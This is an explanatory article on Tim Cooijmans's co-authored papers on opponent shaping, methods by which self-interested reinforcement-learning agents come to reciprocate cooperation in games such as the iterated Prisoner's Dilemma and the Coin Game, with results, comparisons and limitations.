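# Tim Cooijmans and opponent shaping: how self-interested learning agents can come to cooperate

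## Who Tim Cooijmans is, and the problem his papers address

Tim Cooijmans is a machine learning researcher who earned his doctorate at Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montréal, and co-authored four papers on opponent shaping with Aaron Courville of the Université de Montréal. In opponent shaping, a learning agent accounts for how its behaviour changes what other agents learn, and deliberately influences that learning. The four papers address the problem that agents that each learn to increase their own reward often end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

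According to his CV, Cooijmans studied knowledge engineering and operations research at Maastricht University, came to Mila as an intern in 2015, and worked on his doctorate from 2016 to 2023. In *Recurrent Batch Normalization*, a 2017 conference paper, he and four colleagues applied a known method of stabilising neural network training to the step-to-step connections in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. During an internship at Google Brain in 2016, he conceived a generative model of Bach's chorales that later powered a Google Doodle. At DeepMind in 2017, he worked on reducing the noise in a method of approximating gradients.

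He says he turned to multi-agent learning because gradient descent, the standard method of improving a neural network by many small steps, fails there in a way that he thinks can "teach us something about learning in general". His CV lists no post after his doctorate, and he makes no statement on AI safety there or on his Mila page.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

The simplest case of that failure is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) and *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) use the same payoffs. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

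Suppose the other player cooperates: defecting then brings 0 where cooperating would bring −1. Suppose the other defects: defecting brings −2 where cooperating would bring −3. Defection is worth one extra point either way, so two players who each look after themselves get −2 when −1 was available to both. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly yet all end up worse off than if all had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only set of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. (A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions.)

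In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD), the same players meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier moves. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates scores −1 a round, while one who always defects scores 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation gains one point immediately but loses two in the next round. Cooperation is therefore the best response to tit-for-tat, meaning the policy with the highest return against it, as long as a point in the next round is worth more than half a point now. Foerster and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.96, which meets this condition.

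Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium worth −1 a round. Two players who always defect are also in one, worth −2, and the repeated game has infinitely many others. Repetition makes cooperation possible for self-interested players but doesn't guarantee it, and much depends on how they learn. Some retaliatory policies are also less even-handed than tit-for-tat. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that the IPD has extortion policies, which make cooperation the other player's best choice but give most of the gain to the player using them. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) point out in *Meta-Value Learning* that extortion policies do worse against themselves than tit-for-tat does.

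### Why naive learners defect

A naive learner takes gradient steps to improve its own expected return while treating the other players as fixed. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners on the IPD. Each learner's policy consisted of five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Over 50 runs, the pairs finished at an average of −1.98 a round, almost exactly what they would get if both players always defected.

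Naive learners end up defecting because each one's gradient treats the other player's policy as fixed. At the start both policies are more or less random, so neither player's moves depend much on what the other has just done. Cooperating with such an opponent gets nothing in return, and defecting is worth an extra point in every round, just as in the single game. Both players drift towards defection, and once they are there, a player that tries cooperating gets −3. A player could do better by answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, because the other would in time learn to cooperate. But the naive gradient misses this benefit, which comes entirely through a change in the other player's policy. Cooijmans and colleagues note that naive learning does find tit-for-tat if it starts close enough to it. That fits this explanation, since cooperating with a partner who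 already reciprocates raises a player's score at once.

### LOLA and its repairs

Foerster and colleagues called their remedy Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Let the agent and its opponent have policy parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and expected returns V₁ and V₂, and let ∇₁ and ∇₂ be gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The agent computes its update as follows.

1. It imagines the gradient step that a naive opponent would take next, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is the opponent's learning rate.
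2. It evaluates its own return as it would stand after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), in place of V₁(θ₁, θ₂).
3. It differentiates this quantity with respect to θ₁, treating Δθ₂ as a function of θ₁, because the direction in which the opponent learns depends on how the agent plays.

For small steps by the opponent, the resulting rule is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ is the agent's own step size. The first term after θ₁ is ordinary naive learning. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how the opponent's parameters affect the agent's return, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's parameters alter the opponent's learning. In the IPD this term favours reciprocity, since an opponent that faces reciprocity learns to cooperate.

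The third step is crucial. By 2010, Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser had already built a learner that predicted its opponent's next update, but they treated the prediction as a constant. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports that this method ends in unconditional defection. Prediction alone lets an agent prepare for what its opponent is about to learn, but gives the agent no reason to change what the opponent learns.

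Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round in the same IPD experiment, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues also ran mixed pairs. In this comparison, two naive learners got −1.99 each, while a LOLA agent facing a naive learner got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54. Two LOLA agents got −1.04 each, so a player with a naive partner gains by switching to LOLA and gains again if the partner switches too. They also tested a second-order version, which assumes its opponent uses LOLA. Against a LOLA agent it got −1.17, less than the −1.04 that plain LOLA got. This is encouraging evidence that LOLA does not lead to an arms race, though it covers only gradient-based rivals in one small game with exactly computed returns.

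LOLA has two faults. It assumes a naive opponent, and it looks only one learning step ahead. When two LOLA agents meet, each therefore wrongly treats the other as naive. Timon Willi and colleagues, in *COLA* (2022), call this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. LOLA can also push players away from stable fixed points, joint policies at which their learning should settle, and earlier work had suspected that the same inconsistency was the cause. An agent that instead assumes a LOLA opponent is no longer using plain LOLA itself, so two such agents would still be wrong about each other. COLA addresses this by training a model of the updates under a consistency condition, which requires the update an agent expects from its opponent to match the one that an opponent using the same method would make.

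POLA, short for proximal LOLA, addresses another weakness, which is that LOLA's update depends on a neural network's weights even though many settings of those weights produce the same behaviour. Zhao and colleagues applied one LOLA update to each of two networks that had the same architecture and identical IPD policies but different weights, and the resulting policies were very different. When they expressed the five-number policies in other coordinates, LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat.

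A POLA agent instead looks for the policy that earns the most after the opponent responds, minus a penalty for how much its behaviour changes from its current policy. It assumes that the opponent updates in the same way. Because the penalty depends on behaviour rather than weights, identical policies lead to identical updates, at least in the ideal version that the practical algorithms approximate. With recurrent networks that could condition on the whole history of an IPD, LOLA agents often learned to always defect, while POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and still defected against an opponent that never cooperated.

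Each repair leaves the other's problem unsolved. COLA's updates still depend on the parameters, and POLA agents still misjudge how their opponents update. Neither repair removes the problem of the short horizon. POLA can take several imagined steps where LOLA takes one, but Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) found in *Best Response Shaping* that an opponent that optimises for longer can exploit POLA agents.

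### The Coin Game

A five-number policy is a weak test of methods meant for neural networks, so researchers also use the Coin Game, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid, which is three squares by three in Zhao and colleagues' version. The grid holds one coin at a time, either red or blue, and a new one appears when an agent picks it up. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points.

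When both agents chase every coin, half of the coins each one takes belong to the other. On average, the taker then gains 1 point per coin and the other agent loses 1, so both agents average zero. When each takes only its own colour, they can average up to a third of a point per time step. The incentives are the same as in the IPD, but cooperating and defecting take several moves, and an agent must learn to carry out these moves and recognise them in its partner. The agents also have to estimate the return for a pair of policies from play, because no formula gives it exactly.

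In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when each agent could read the other's parameters, and about 60 per cent when they had to infer the other's policy from its moves. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, LOLA agents quickly learned to always defect, while POLA agents came close to the cooperative maximum. Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing their figures directly with those of Foerster and colleagues.

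### Why the group did not simply share rewards

A much easier way to make agents cooperate is to reward each of them for their combined return. Aghajohari and colleagues grant in *Best Response Shaping* that training both IPD players this way produces constant cooperation, and that a designer who cares mainly about social welfare could do it. They object that such agents do not reciprocate. Against a player that always defects, an agent trained this way keeps cooperating and gets −3 a round, while the defector gets 0 and has no reason to change.

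Cooijmans and colleagues also say that methods that alter the objective, by sharing reward or encouraging fairness, could achieve cooperation "for the wrong reasons". They want cooperation "only where *self-interest* warrants it". *Best Response Shaping* gives a climate treaty as an everyday example. Each of two countries would like the other to limit its emissions while its own industry runs freely, and an effective treaty would probably have to enforce the agreed limits with the threat of penalties.

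The strength of the objection depends on who controls the agents. If one designer trains all of them and they will never meet an outsider, shared reward looks adequate and is far simpler. The case for reciprocity is strong when the agents belong to different owners, because no owner can count on the others to train for the common good. Best Response Shaping, from the Mila group, also includes an optional training term that encourages an agent to cooperate with copies of itself. In symmetric games, this term is equivalent to shared reward.

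### The four papers

Cooijmans is first author of Meta-Value Learning, second author of Best Response Shaping, and third author of LOQA and Advantage Alignment, the latest of the four. ML Anthology's *Cooijmans, Tim* lists LOQA and Advantage Alignment under the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and an early version of Meta-Value Learning under a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The bibliography *Tim Cooijmans* lists Best Response Shaping under the Reinforcement Learning Journal (RLJ).

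| Paper | Year and venue | Authors, in order | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Value Learning | 2023, ICML workshop (early version) | Cooijmans, Aghajohari, Courville | Judge policies by the returns that follow over many later learning steps |
| Best Response Shaping | 2024, RLJ | Aghajohari, Cooijmans, Duque, Akatsuka, Courville | Train against an opponent that approximates the best response |
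| LOQA | 2024, ICLR | Aghajohari and Duque (equal contribution), Cooijmans, Courville | Influence the opponent's Q-values, the returns it expects from each action |
| Advantage Alignment | 2025, ICLR | Duque, Aghajohari, Cooijmans, Ciuca, Zhang, Gidel, Courville | Raise the probability of actions that benefit both players |

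## Looking further ahead than one learning step: Meta-Value Learning and Best Response Shaping

The Mila group tried two ways to look further ahead in the opponent's learning than LOLA and POLA do. In Meta-Value Learning (MeVa), the agent counts the returns from all future learning steps, giving less weight to later ones. In Best Response Shaping (BRS), the agent trains against an opponent that behaves as though it had already finished learning.

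### Learning as a game of its own

MeVa treats learning as a game, the meta-game, in which one turn is a whole episode of the underlying game. The state is the pair of policies the players currently use. A move is a change to one's own policy, and the reward for a turn is the return those current policies earn. Planning ahead in the meta-game therefore means planning how both players will learn.

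Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, had already trained agents on such a game. Their method, M-FOS, learns a second-level policy that maps both players' current policies to the agent's policy for the next episode, which can differ from the last one by any amount. M-FOS learns by trial and error how the opponent reacts, so it doesn't need a model of how the opponent learns.

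In the IPD, M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round against a naive learner, which got −2.14. The naive learner could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting, so M-FOS must have been profiting from the time the learner took to adapt. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating enough, then switched repeatedly between near-extortion and defection. They also tried an opponent that saw M-FOS's next policy and played the best response to it. M-FOS then settled on something close to the extortion policies that Press and Dyson had described, and got −0.71. Lu and colleagues knew of no earlier learning algorithm that had discovered such a policy.

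Cooijmans and colleagues object that M-FOS gives up the gradual improvement that defines learning. They argue that it learns how to act in the meta-game rather than how to learn, and that it disrupts naive and LOLA learners by changing its policy arbitrarily fast. Two earlier methods, Meta-PG and Meta-MAPG, kept the gradual steps but assumed that every player was a naive learner, which is much the same mistake as LOLA's.

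### The meta-value

MeVa agents still learn by small gradient steps, but they follow the gradient of a different function. Let x be the pair of policies and f(x) the returns it earns. The meta-value V satisfies

V(x) = f(x) + γV(x′), with x′ = x + α∇V(x)

Here α is the learning rate, and ∇V(x) contains the gradient of each player's meta-value with respect to that player's own parameters. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is separate from the discount inside the IPD. The meta-value of a pair of policies is the return the players get from it now, plus the discounted meta-value of the pair they will reach after one more learning step. That second pair's meta-value includes the third's, and so on.

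The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. If γ is 0, V is just f and the players are naive learners. If γ is 0.95, as in the tournaments below, the weights on all the steps add up to 20, so the agent looks roughly 20 steps ahead.

The definition is also consistent, because x′ is the point the players reach when they all follow the gradient of V. MeVa therefore assumes that every player, including the agent itself, learns by the same rule, whereas a LOLA agent treats its opponent as a naive learner and its own policy as fixed.

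The equation is circular because finding x′ requires the gradient of V, and V depends on x′. Cooijmans and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate V.

1. They start from a random pair of policies and let the players learn for a number of steps, each following the gradient of the network's current estimate.
2. At every point along the way, they compare the network's estimate for x with the return f(x) plus γ times its estimate for the next point. The gap is the temporal-difference error.
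3. They adjust the network to reduce the squared error, then begin again with new policies.

If the opponent learns by some other rule, its real updates go into the trajectory and the network learns what they lead to. An early workshop version, *Learning with Learning Awareness using Meta-Values*, argues that the new gradient is more trustworthy than the ordinary one because it is derived from observing the actual effects of optimisation.

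The paper also links the method to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each available action and picks the best. Here the actions are changes of policy, which are too many to list, but the gradient of V gives the best small change. Cooijmans and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that Q-learning converges in games of this kind when agents learn independently. It appeared to converge reliably in their experiments, though the details of training mattered. They normally trained the network on many values of γ at once, and when they fixed γ at 0.95 in the IPD, the players ended in mutual defection.

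### What the longer horizon changes

The first test was the Logistic Game, in which each player's policy is a single number, so every pair of policies can be plotted in two dimensions. The game has two stable points. Both players prefer the same one, but neither player can get there from the other point by changing only their own policy. Naive learners go to whichever point is nearer. LOLA only slightly enlarged the region that leads to the better point, and making its imagined learning steps bigger helped little. COLA did better but overshot as its step size grew. With γ above 0.9, MeVa reached the better point from every starting point surveyed.

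Cooijmans and colleagues then ran tournaments in three repeated games, with five-number policies and exactly computed returns. The games were the IPD, Matching Pennies (in which one player wins what the other loses) and Chicken. In Chicken, a player who goes straight while the other swerves takes 1 point from the other, but if both go straight, each loses 100. The table gives MeVa's average return first and its opponent's second.

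| MeVa against | IPD | Matching Pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.55 / −2.00 | 0.24 / −0.24 | 0.96 / −0.98 |
| LOLA | −1.15 / −1.03 | 0.30 / −0.30 | −0.23 / 0.14 |
| Itself | −1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

In the IPD, two MeVa agents cooperate and score close to −1, the payoff for full cooperation. Against a naive learner, MeVa uses extortion and scores far better than −1, while the naive learner gets no more than it would from mutual defection. Plots of the learning process show MeVa adopting an extortion policy almost immediately, then adjusting it as the naive learner adapts until the terms are about as lopsided as possible. This kind of extortion is impossible in Matching Pennies because there is no joint gain to bargain over, so MeVa's winnings there must come from exploiting how its opponents learn.

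Two LOLA agents got −1.04 in the same IPD tournament, so MeVa's longer horizon brought no extra cooperation in that game. Against a naive learner, LOLA got −1.36 and its partner −1.38, which is nearly even. Compared with LOLA, then, MeVa mostly added extortion in the IPD. In Chicken, the longer horizon did help MeVa agents do well against each other. They averaged −0.08, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.64 because they sometimes crashed. But LOLA scored higher than MeVa when the two met in Chicken, and slightly higher in the IPD.

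Cooijmans and colleagues did not play MeVa against M-FOS because they saw no fair way to train the two together. They reran M-FOS with its original code, and against a naive learner it scored −0.56, almost the same as MeVa. Against LOLA it only drew, at −1.02 each. Lu and colleagues had reported that M-FOS beat LOLA, −0.73 to −2.09, but they had trained that version with a genetic algorithm. Their version trained with policy gradients had also drawn.

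### Why the same method extorts and cooperates

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer an explanation for this double behaviour. A naive learner adapts to whatever it faces, so an agent that can shape it does best by leaving it just enough reason to cooperate. Another extortionist doesn't give way like that, so the agent does better against it by becoming more cooperative. They trained agents to extort naive learners in the IPD, then paired two of them, and the extortion policies became cooperative.

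They also gave LOLA more imagined steps. Pairs of LOLA agents cooperated with a few steps, but with many, each tried to extort the other and both did badly. By then the imagined opponent, which learns naively at every step, had moved too far from the real one. A longer horizon on its own therefore pushes agents towards extortion. MeVa probably avoids this in self-play because its trajectories contain the opponent's real updates, though nobody has tested that explanation on MeVa directly.

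Cooijmans and colleagues trained separate networks for naive, LOLA and MeVa opponents, so the tournament doesn't show that a single network can both extort naive learners and cooperate with another MeVa agent. No MeVa agent had to work out what kind of opponent it was facing. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents that did have to infer this from play, and these agents still extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other.

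### The limits of Meta-Value Learning

Cooijmans and colleagues acknowledge that Meta-Value Learning requires an agent to see its opponent's parameters, because the meta-value network takes both players' parameters as input. They argue that this is not necessarily unrealistic, since the meta-value is only a means of finding good policies, which can then be used without further training. That seems fair when one designer trains both players, but it doesn't help an agent shape the learning of an opponent whose parameters it can't see.

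MeVa's main problem is scale. A network can easily take five numbers per player as input, but a policy that is itself a neural network has far more parameters, and feeding one network into another is hard. *Meta-Value Learning* suggests summarising each policy by its behaviour instead, but leaves this to future work. Like LOLA, MeVa also fails to preserve the Nash equilibria of the original game, so players who have reached one may still move away from it.

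This behaviour does not require access to the opponent's parameters. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a learning rule, DUOS, that uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. After 50 matches of the IPD, a naive learner facing DUOS cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4 per cent. Two copies of DUOS ended up cooperating with each other in 99.8 per cent of rounds. In the Coin Game, however, the rule reduced to ordinary learning with no shaping.

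### Best Response Shaping and its detective

With BRS, the group moved to neural-network policies and the Coin Game. Aghajohari and colleagues observe that an opponent with enough time will find the best response to whatever policy the agent settles on. The agent should therefore choose the policy that earns it the most once the opponent has responded.

The best response changes whenever the agent changes, and recomputing it each time would be far too slow. Aghajohari and colleagues instead train a single network, the detective, to play the best response to any agent it plays against. The detective's move depends on the state of the game and the agent's policy.

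In the Coin Game, the detective learns about the agent by simulation, rather than by taking in its parameters as MeVa does. For each possible move, the detective simulates making that move and then playing at random against the agent for a few steps, and it averages its own return over 16 such continuations. If the agent tends to punish the theft of a coin, moves that steal one score worse in these simulations. The averages, one per move, serve as the detective's information about its opponent.

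Training alternates between the two sides. The detective learns to increase its own return against past versions of the agent, with a little random noise added for variety. The agent then plays the detective and follows the gradient

E[ R₁ Σₜ ( ∇log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇log π₂(bₜ | π₁, sₜ) ) ]

where R₁ is the agent's return, π₁ and π₂ are the policies of agent and detective, aₜ and bₜ are their moves in state sₜ, and ∇ is taken with respect to the agent's parameters. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes the agent's own successful moves more likely. The second makes the *detective's* moves more likely when they have gone well for the agent. The agent can bring this about only by changing what the detective finds in its simulations, so it learns to behave in ways that make cooperation the detective's best option. LOQA's update has the same two parts, as the gradient in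 *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) makes plain.

### BRS against POLA in the Coin Game

BRS agents learned tit-for-tat in a six-round IPD, where the detective could search all its possible sequences of moves. The main test was the Coin Game, played in 50-step games. Aghajohari and colleagues compared three BRS agents with six POLA agents that they trained using POLA's published code.

Best Response Shaping evaluates agents against a tree-search opponent, which approximates the best response by simulating many continuations against the agent before each move. This opponent cooperated fully with BRS agents. Against POLA agents it sometimes defected, and earned more than it would have by always cooperating. Since the tree search wasn't used to train the BRS agents for this game, their success doesn't depend on quirks of the detective.

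BRS agents averaged 0.33 a step with one another and POLA agents 0.23, where full cooperation gives 0.34. The POLA average combines two kinds of agent. Four of the six were fairly cooperative but open to exploitation, while the other two exploited their partners and could not cooperate with themselves.

POLA did better than BRS against an opponent that always defects, scoring −0.03 to BRS's −0.11. An agent that never retaliates would score −0.31, so both do retaliate. In games between the two, however, BRS agents retaliated in 798 of the 950 cases where POLA agents broke their cooperation by defecting, while POLA agents retaliated in only 22 of the 72 cases where BRS agents did so. POLA's better score against the constant defector may therefore come more from a general readiness to defect than from a habit of retaliating.

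The strength of this evidence depends on the game. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, concluded that the Coin Game is inadequate for analysing interactions that extend over time, even though it was supposed to improve on the IPD by adding them.

### What the self-play term does

The BRS agents in these comparisons trained against copies of themselves as well as against the detective. In self-play, each agent's gradient ran through the moves of both players. When Aghajohari and colleagues removed the self-play term, the agents became exploitative.

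In the six-round IPD, the agents learned a variant of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round and copies its opponent from then on. If the game continues indefinitely, an opponent does best to cooperate throughout, which gets it −3 once and −1 a round afterwards. Defecting first and cooperating later gets it −2, then −3, then −1 a round. But two agents with this policy defect for ever, because both defect in the first round and then copy each other. With exactly computed returns, the agents learned full extortion policies, as M-FOS had. In the Coin Game, they got a high return against the tree-search opponent, which cooperated a lot to get a little cooperation back, and they also exploited opponents that always cooperated.

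A best-responding opponent will accept any terms that are slightly better than the alternative, so an agent trained only against such an opponent learns to offer the worst terms the opponent will accept. In that training, the agent never sees what happens when its partner bargains just as hard.

The self-play term supplies this, but it does so by sharing reward. In a symmetric game, two copies of one policy have the same expected return, so a change to their shared policy that raises one copy's return raises the total by twice as much. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that the term's gradient is proportional to the one two players would follow if both were rewarded for their combined return. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where the total never changes, the term has no effect.

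This qualifies the claim that BRS produces cooperation from self-interest alone. The detective teaches the agent to reciprocate, which the shared reward would not do, but the agent's fairness and its willingness to cooperate with copies of itself come from the shared reward. BRS's self-play score of 0.33 against POLA's 0.23 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because BRS trained directly for that pairing and POLA did not. One could defend the shared reward on selfish grounds, since an agent that expects to meet copies of itself would want to cooperate with them, but the agent gives up what it could have earned by extorting everyone else. DUOS similarly credits both copies with their average return in the self-play part of its training. In MeVa, each player pursues only its own return.

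BRS is so far a method for two players. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that one detective could stand in for all the opponents in a larger game, but they did not test this. They also warn that past versions of a single agent may be too alike to train a good detective in more complex games. The lack of variety hardly mattered in the Coin Game, where BRS did almost as well, though less consistently, when the detective trained only against the current agent.

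## Influencing the other player through its expected returns: LOQA and Advantage Alignment

Best Response Shaping needs a second network, the detective, to predict how an opponent will respond to the agent. LOQA, short for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, replaces that network with an assumption about how the opponent chooses its actions. Advantage Alignment simplifies LOQA so that opponent shaping requires only a small change to an ordinary learning algorithm.

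### LOQA's model of the opponent

The opponent's Q-value Q²(s, b) is the return it expects after taking action b in situation s. Aghajohari and colleagues assume that the opponent picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

π²(b | s) ≈ exp Q²(s, b) / Σ exp Q²(s, b′)

The sum runs over all the opponent's possible actions b′. If one action's Q-value is 1 higher than another's, the opponent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. The opponent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value.

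Those prospects depend on the agent. What the opponent can expect after defecting, for example, depends on whether the agent retaliates. By changing its own policy, the agent therefore changes the opponent's Q-values and, if the assumption holds, the opponent's behaviour. In the notation used for BRS, LOQA agents follow the gradient

E[ Σₜ A¹ₜ ( ∇log π¹(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇log π̂²(bₜ | sₜ) ) ]

where π̂² is the opponent's policy according to the assumption and A¹ₜ is the agent's advantage, which measures how much better things turned out than the agent's average expectation in that situation. As in BRS, the first term is ordinary reinforcement learning and the second favours opponent moves that have gone well for the agent. Here the agent exerts this influence through its later play, which can raise the return the opponent gets from those moves.

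LOQA estimates the second term by working out how the agent's later moves affected the rewards the opponent received after its own move. The estimate uses games already played and requires no imagined learning steps or second derivatives, so each update has the same complexity as in standard reinforcement learning. LOQA also requires Q-values for the actions the opponent did not take. Aghajohari and colleagues gave the agent access to the opponent's Q-function, though they note that the agent could use its own estimate instead.

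### How LOQA leads to reciprocity

Suppose that an agent and its opponent in the IPD both start by choosing at random. If the agent begins to defect more often after the opponent defects, it lowers the opponent's Q-value for defecting, and the opponent learns to defect less. The agent can also raise the opponent's Q-value for cooperating by cooperating more often after the opponent cooperates.

The payoffs given earlier show how strong this effect can be. Suppose the opponent's later moves will be random and the discount factor is 0.96. If the agent ignores what the opponent does, defecting is worth 1 point more to the opponent than cooperating, and LOQA's formula predicts that the opponent will cooperate 27 per cent of the time. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, it will cooperate in the next round only if the opponent cooperates now. The agent's cooperation is worth 2 points to the opponent,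 or 1.92 after discounting, so cooperating becomes worth 0.92 points more than defecting, and the predicted rate of cooperation rises to 72 per cent.

In experiments with five-number policies, LOQA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat after about 15 minutes of training. Their probabilities of cooperating stayed some way from 0 and 1, and Aghajohari and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the formula for the opponent's policy never makes any action certain. The other is that agents that nearly always cooperate have little experience of defection, and they become less likely to retaliate as training continues. This can weaken the other agent's incentive to cooperate.

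### LOQA in the Coin Game

Aghajohari and colleagues trained ten LOQA agents with recurrent networks in the three-by-three Coin Game. The agents averaged 0.30 a step with one another, where full cooperation gives 0.35. Against an opponent that always defects they got −0.05, close to POLA's −0.03. Training took about 2 hours on one processor, compared with 8 hours for POLA. (An appendix gives only 15 minutes for LOQA.)

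LOQA reaches cooperation in the Coin Game without shared reward. Its agents train against themselves and stored past versions, but each copy's update uses only its own advantages, so self-play doesn't amount to shared reward as it does in BRS. Agents trained without self-play did nearly as well, though they cooperated less with one another.

Like MeVa, LOQA can still use its influence to exploit a player that adapts without shaping in return. A later revision of *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a test in which a version of LOQA that computed expectations exactly faced simpler learners in a two-action game. LOQA kept defecting until the other player gave in and cooperated.

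Larger grids make the Coin Game harder because retaliation takes more steps, and an agent is less likely to discover it through random moves. Aghajohari and colleagues compared LOQA with POLA and M-FOS on grids up to 7×7, with three runs of each method per size. They multiplied the returns by the greatest possible distance to a coin so that the same standard could apply to every grid size. To pass the strong threshold, agents had to score at least 0.2 with each other, which rules out agents that always defect, and at least −0.2 against a constant defector, which rules out agents that always cooperate.

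Every LOQA run passed on grids up to six by six, and all but one passed on the largest. No POLA or M-FOS run passed on any grid larger than three by three. LOQA also reached the lower thresholds at least ten times faster.

This is good evidence that LOQA scales better, but how much better is uncertain. Aghajohari and colleagues set the strong threshold high because LOQA's returns on large grids were much higher than those of the other methods. They also ran POLA and M-FOS at every grid size with the settings from those methods' published code, but gave LOQA a larger batch size for these tests. POLA and M-FOS might have done better with more tuning.

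LOQA's designers acknowledge two limits. The method cannot shape an opponent whose behaviour doesn't follow its Q-values, and it works only when players choose from a list of separate actions. With a continuous range of actions, the sum in the formula becomes an integral that is too hard to compute.

### From LOQA to Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues remove the second limit in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. They keep LOQA's assumption but add a number β, which sets how strongly the opponent favours actions with higher Q-values. They then simplify LOQA's second term as follows.

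1. They drop the sum over the opponent's possible actions, so that log π̂² becomes βQ². The term is now βA¹ₜ∇Q²(sₜ, bₜ).
2. They write out the gradient of Q². The agent affects the opponent's return through its later moves, so the gradient is a sum over those moves. Each one contributes ∇log π¹ for that move, multiplied by the opponent's advantage at the time.
3. They regroup the terms by the agent's moves. Each move's ∇log π¹ is now multiplied by the opponent's current advantage and by the total of the agent's earlier advantages.

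The result has the same form as ordinary policy-gradient learning, except that a modified advantage replaces the agent's own:

A\*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ ( Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ ) A²ₜ

Here γ is the discount factor, and the sum covers all rounds k before the current round t. The formula gives older rounds less weight, though a direct derivation would weight all rounds equally. Duque and colleagues found that a version with equal weights, which divides the sum by t + 1 to stop it from growing, works better in practice.

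The effect of the added term depends on the sign of the agent's earlier advantages, which shows whether the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and the sign of the opponent's current advantage, which shows whether the present moves are good for the opponent.

| Agent's earlier advantages | Opponent's advantage now | Effect on the agent's current action | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
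| Positive | Positive | More likely | Cooperative |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely | Empathetic |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely | Vengeful |
| Negative | Negative | More likely | Spiteful |

An example from the IPD shows how this produces reciprocity. Suppose both players choose at random, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Averaging over the opponent's possible actions, we find that cooperating now leaves the agent half a point below its average, so A¹ₜ = −0.5, and the opponent one point above its own, so A²ₜ = +1. An ordinary learner would cooperate less because A¹ₜ is negative.

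If the opponent cooperated in the last round, the agent's advantage in that round was +1 on average. Counting only that round, the modified advantage of cooperating is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = +0.31, so the agent learns to cooperate more. If the opponent defected, the agent's advantage in that round was −1 and the modified advantage of cooperating is −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31, so the agent learns to cooperate less. Together, these responses make up tit-for-tat, and they appear at the point in training where naive learners start to drift towards defection.

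### Using it with a standard algorithm

Advantage Alignment changes only the advantage, so it fits into Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The resulting method, Proximal Advantage Alignment, puts A\* where PPO normally uses the agent's own advantage. PPO compares each action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. Once that ratio moves beyond a narrow band around 1, PPO stops rewarding further change in the same direction, which keeps updates small.

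With more than two players, the opponent's advantage is replaced by the sum of all the other players' advantages, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes. Because the update is simple, it has also been practical to try on language models, as in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025).

The update still requires the agent to estimate the opponent's advantage, which in practice means training a network on the opponent's rewards. A forum post, *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, points out that the agent must see those rewards and estimate the advantage well, and that the theory doesn't specify how accurate the estimate must be. Seeing the opponent's rewards is a weaker requirement than access to its parameters, which MeVa needs. It is easy to meet in a simulation, but companies or governments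 may have good reason to hide what they stand to gain. The post also warns that a player with a much better model of the other could use shaping to manipulate it.

### Results in the IPD and the Coin Game

Duque and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 16-round games of the IPD. Across ten runs, the agents consistently learned policies that resembled tit-for-tat.

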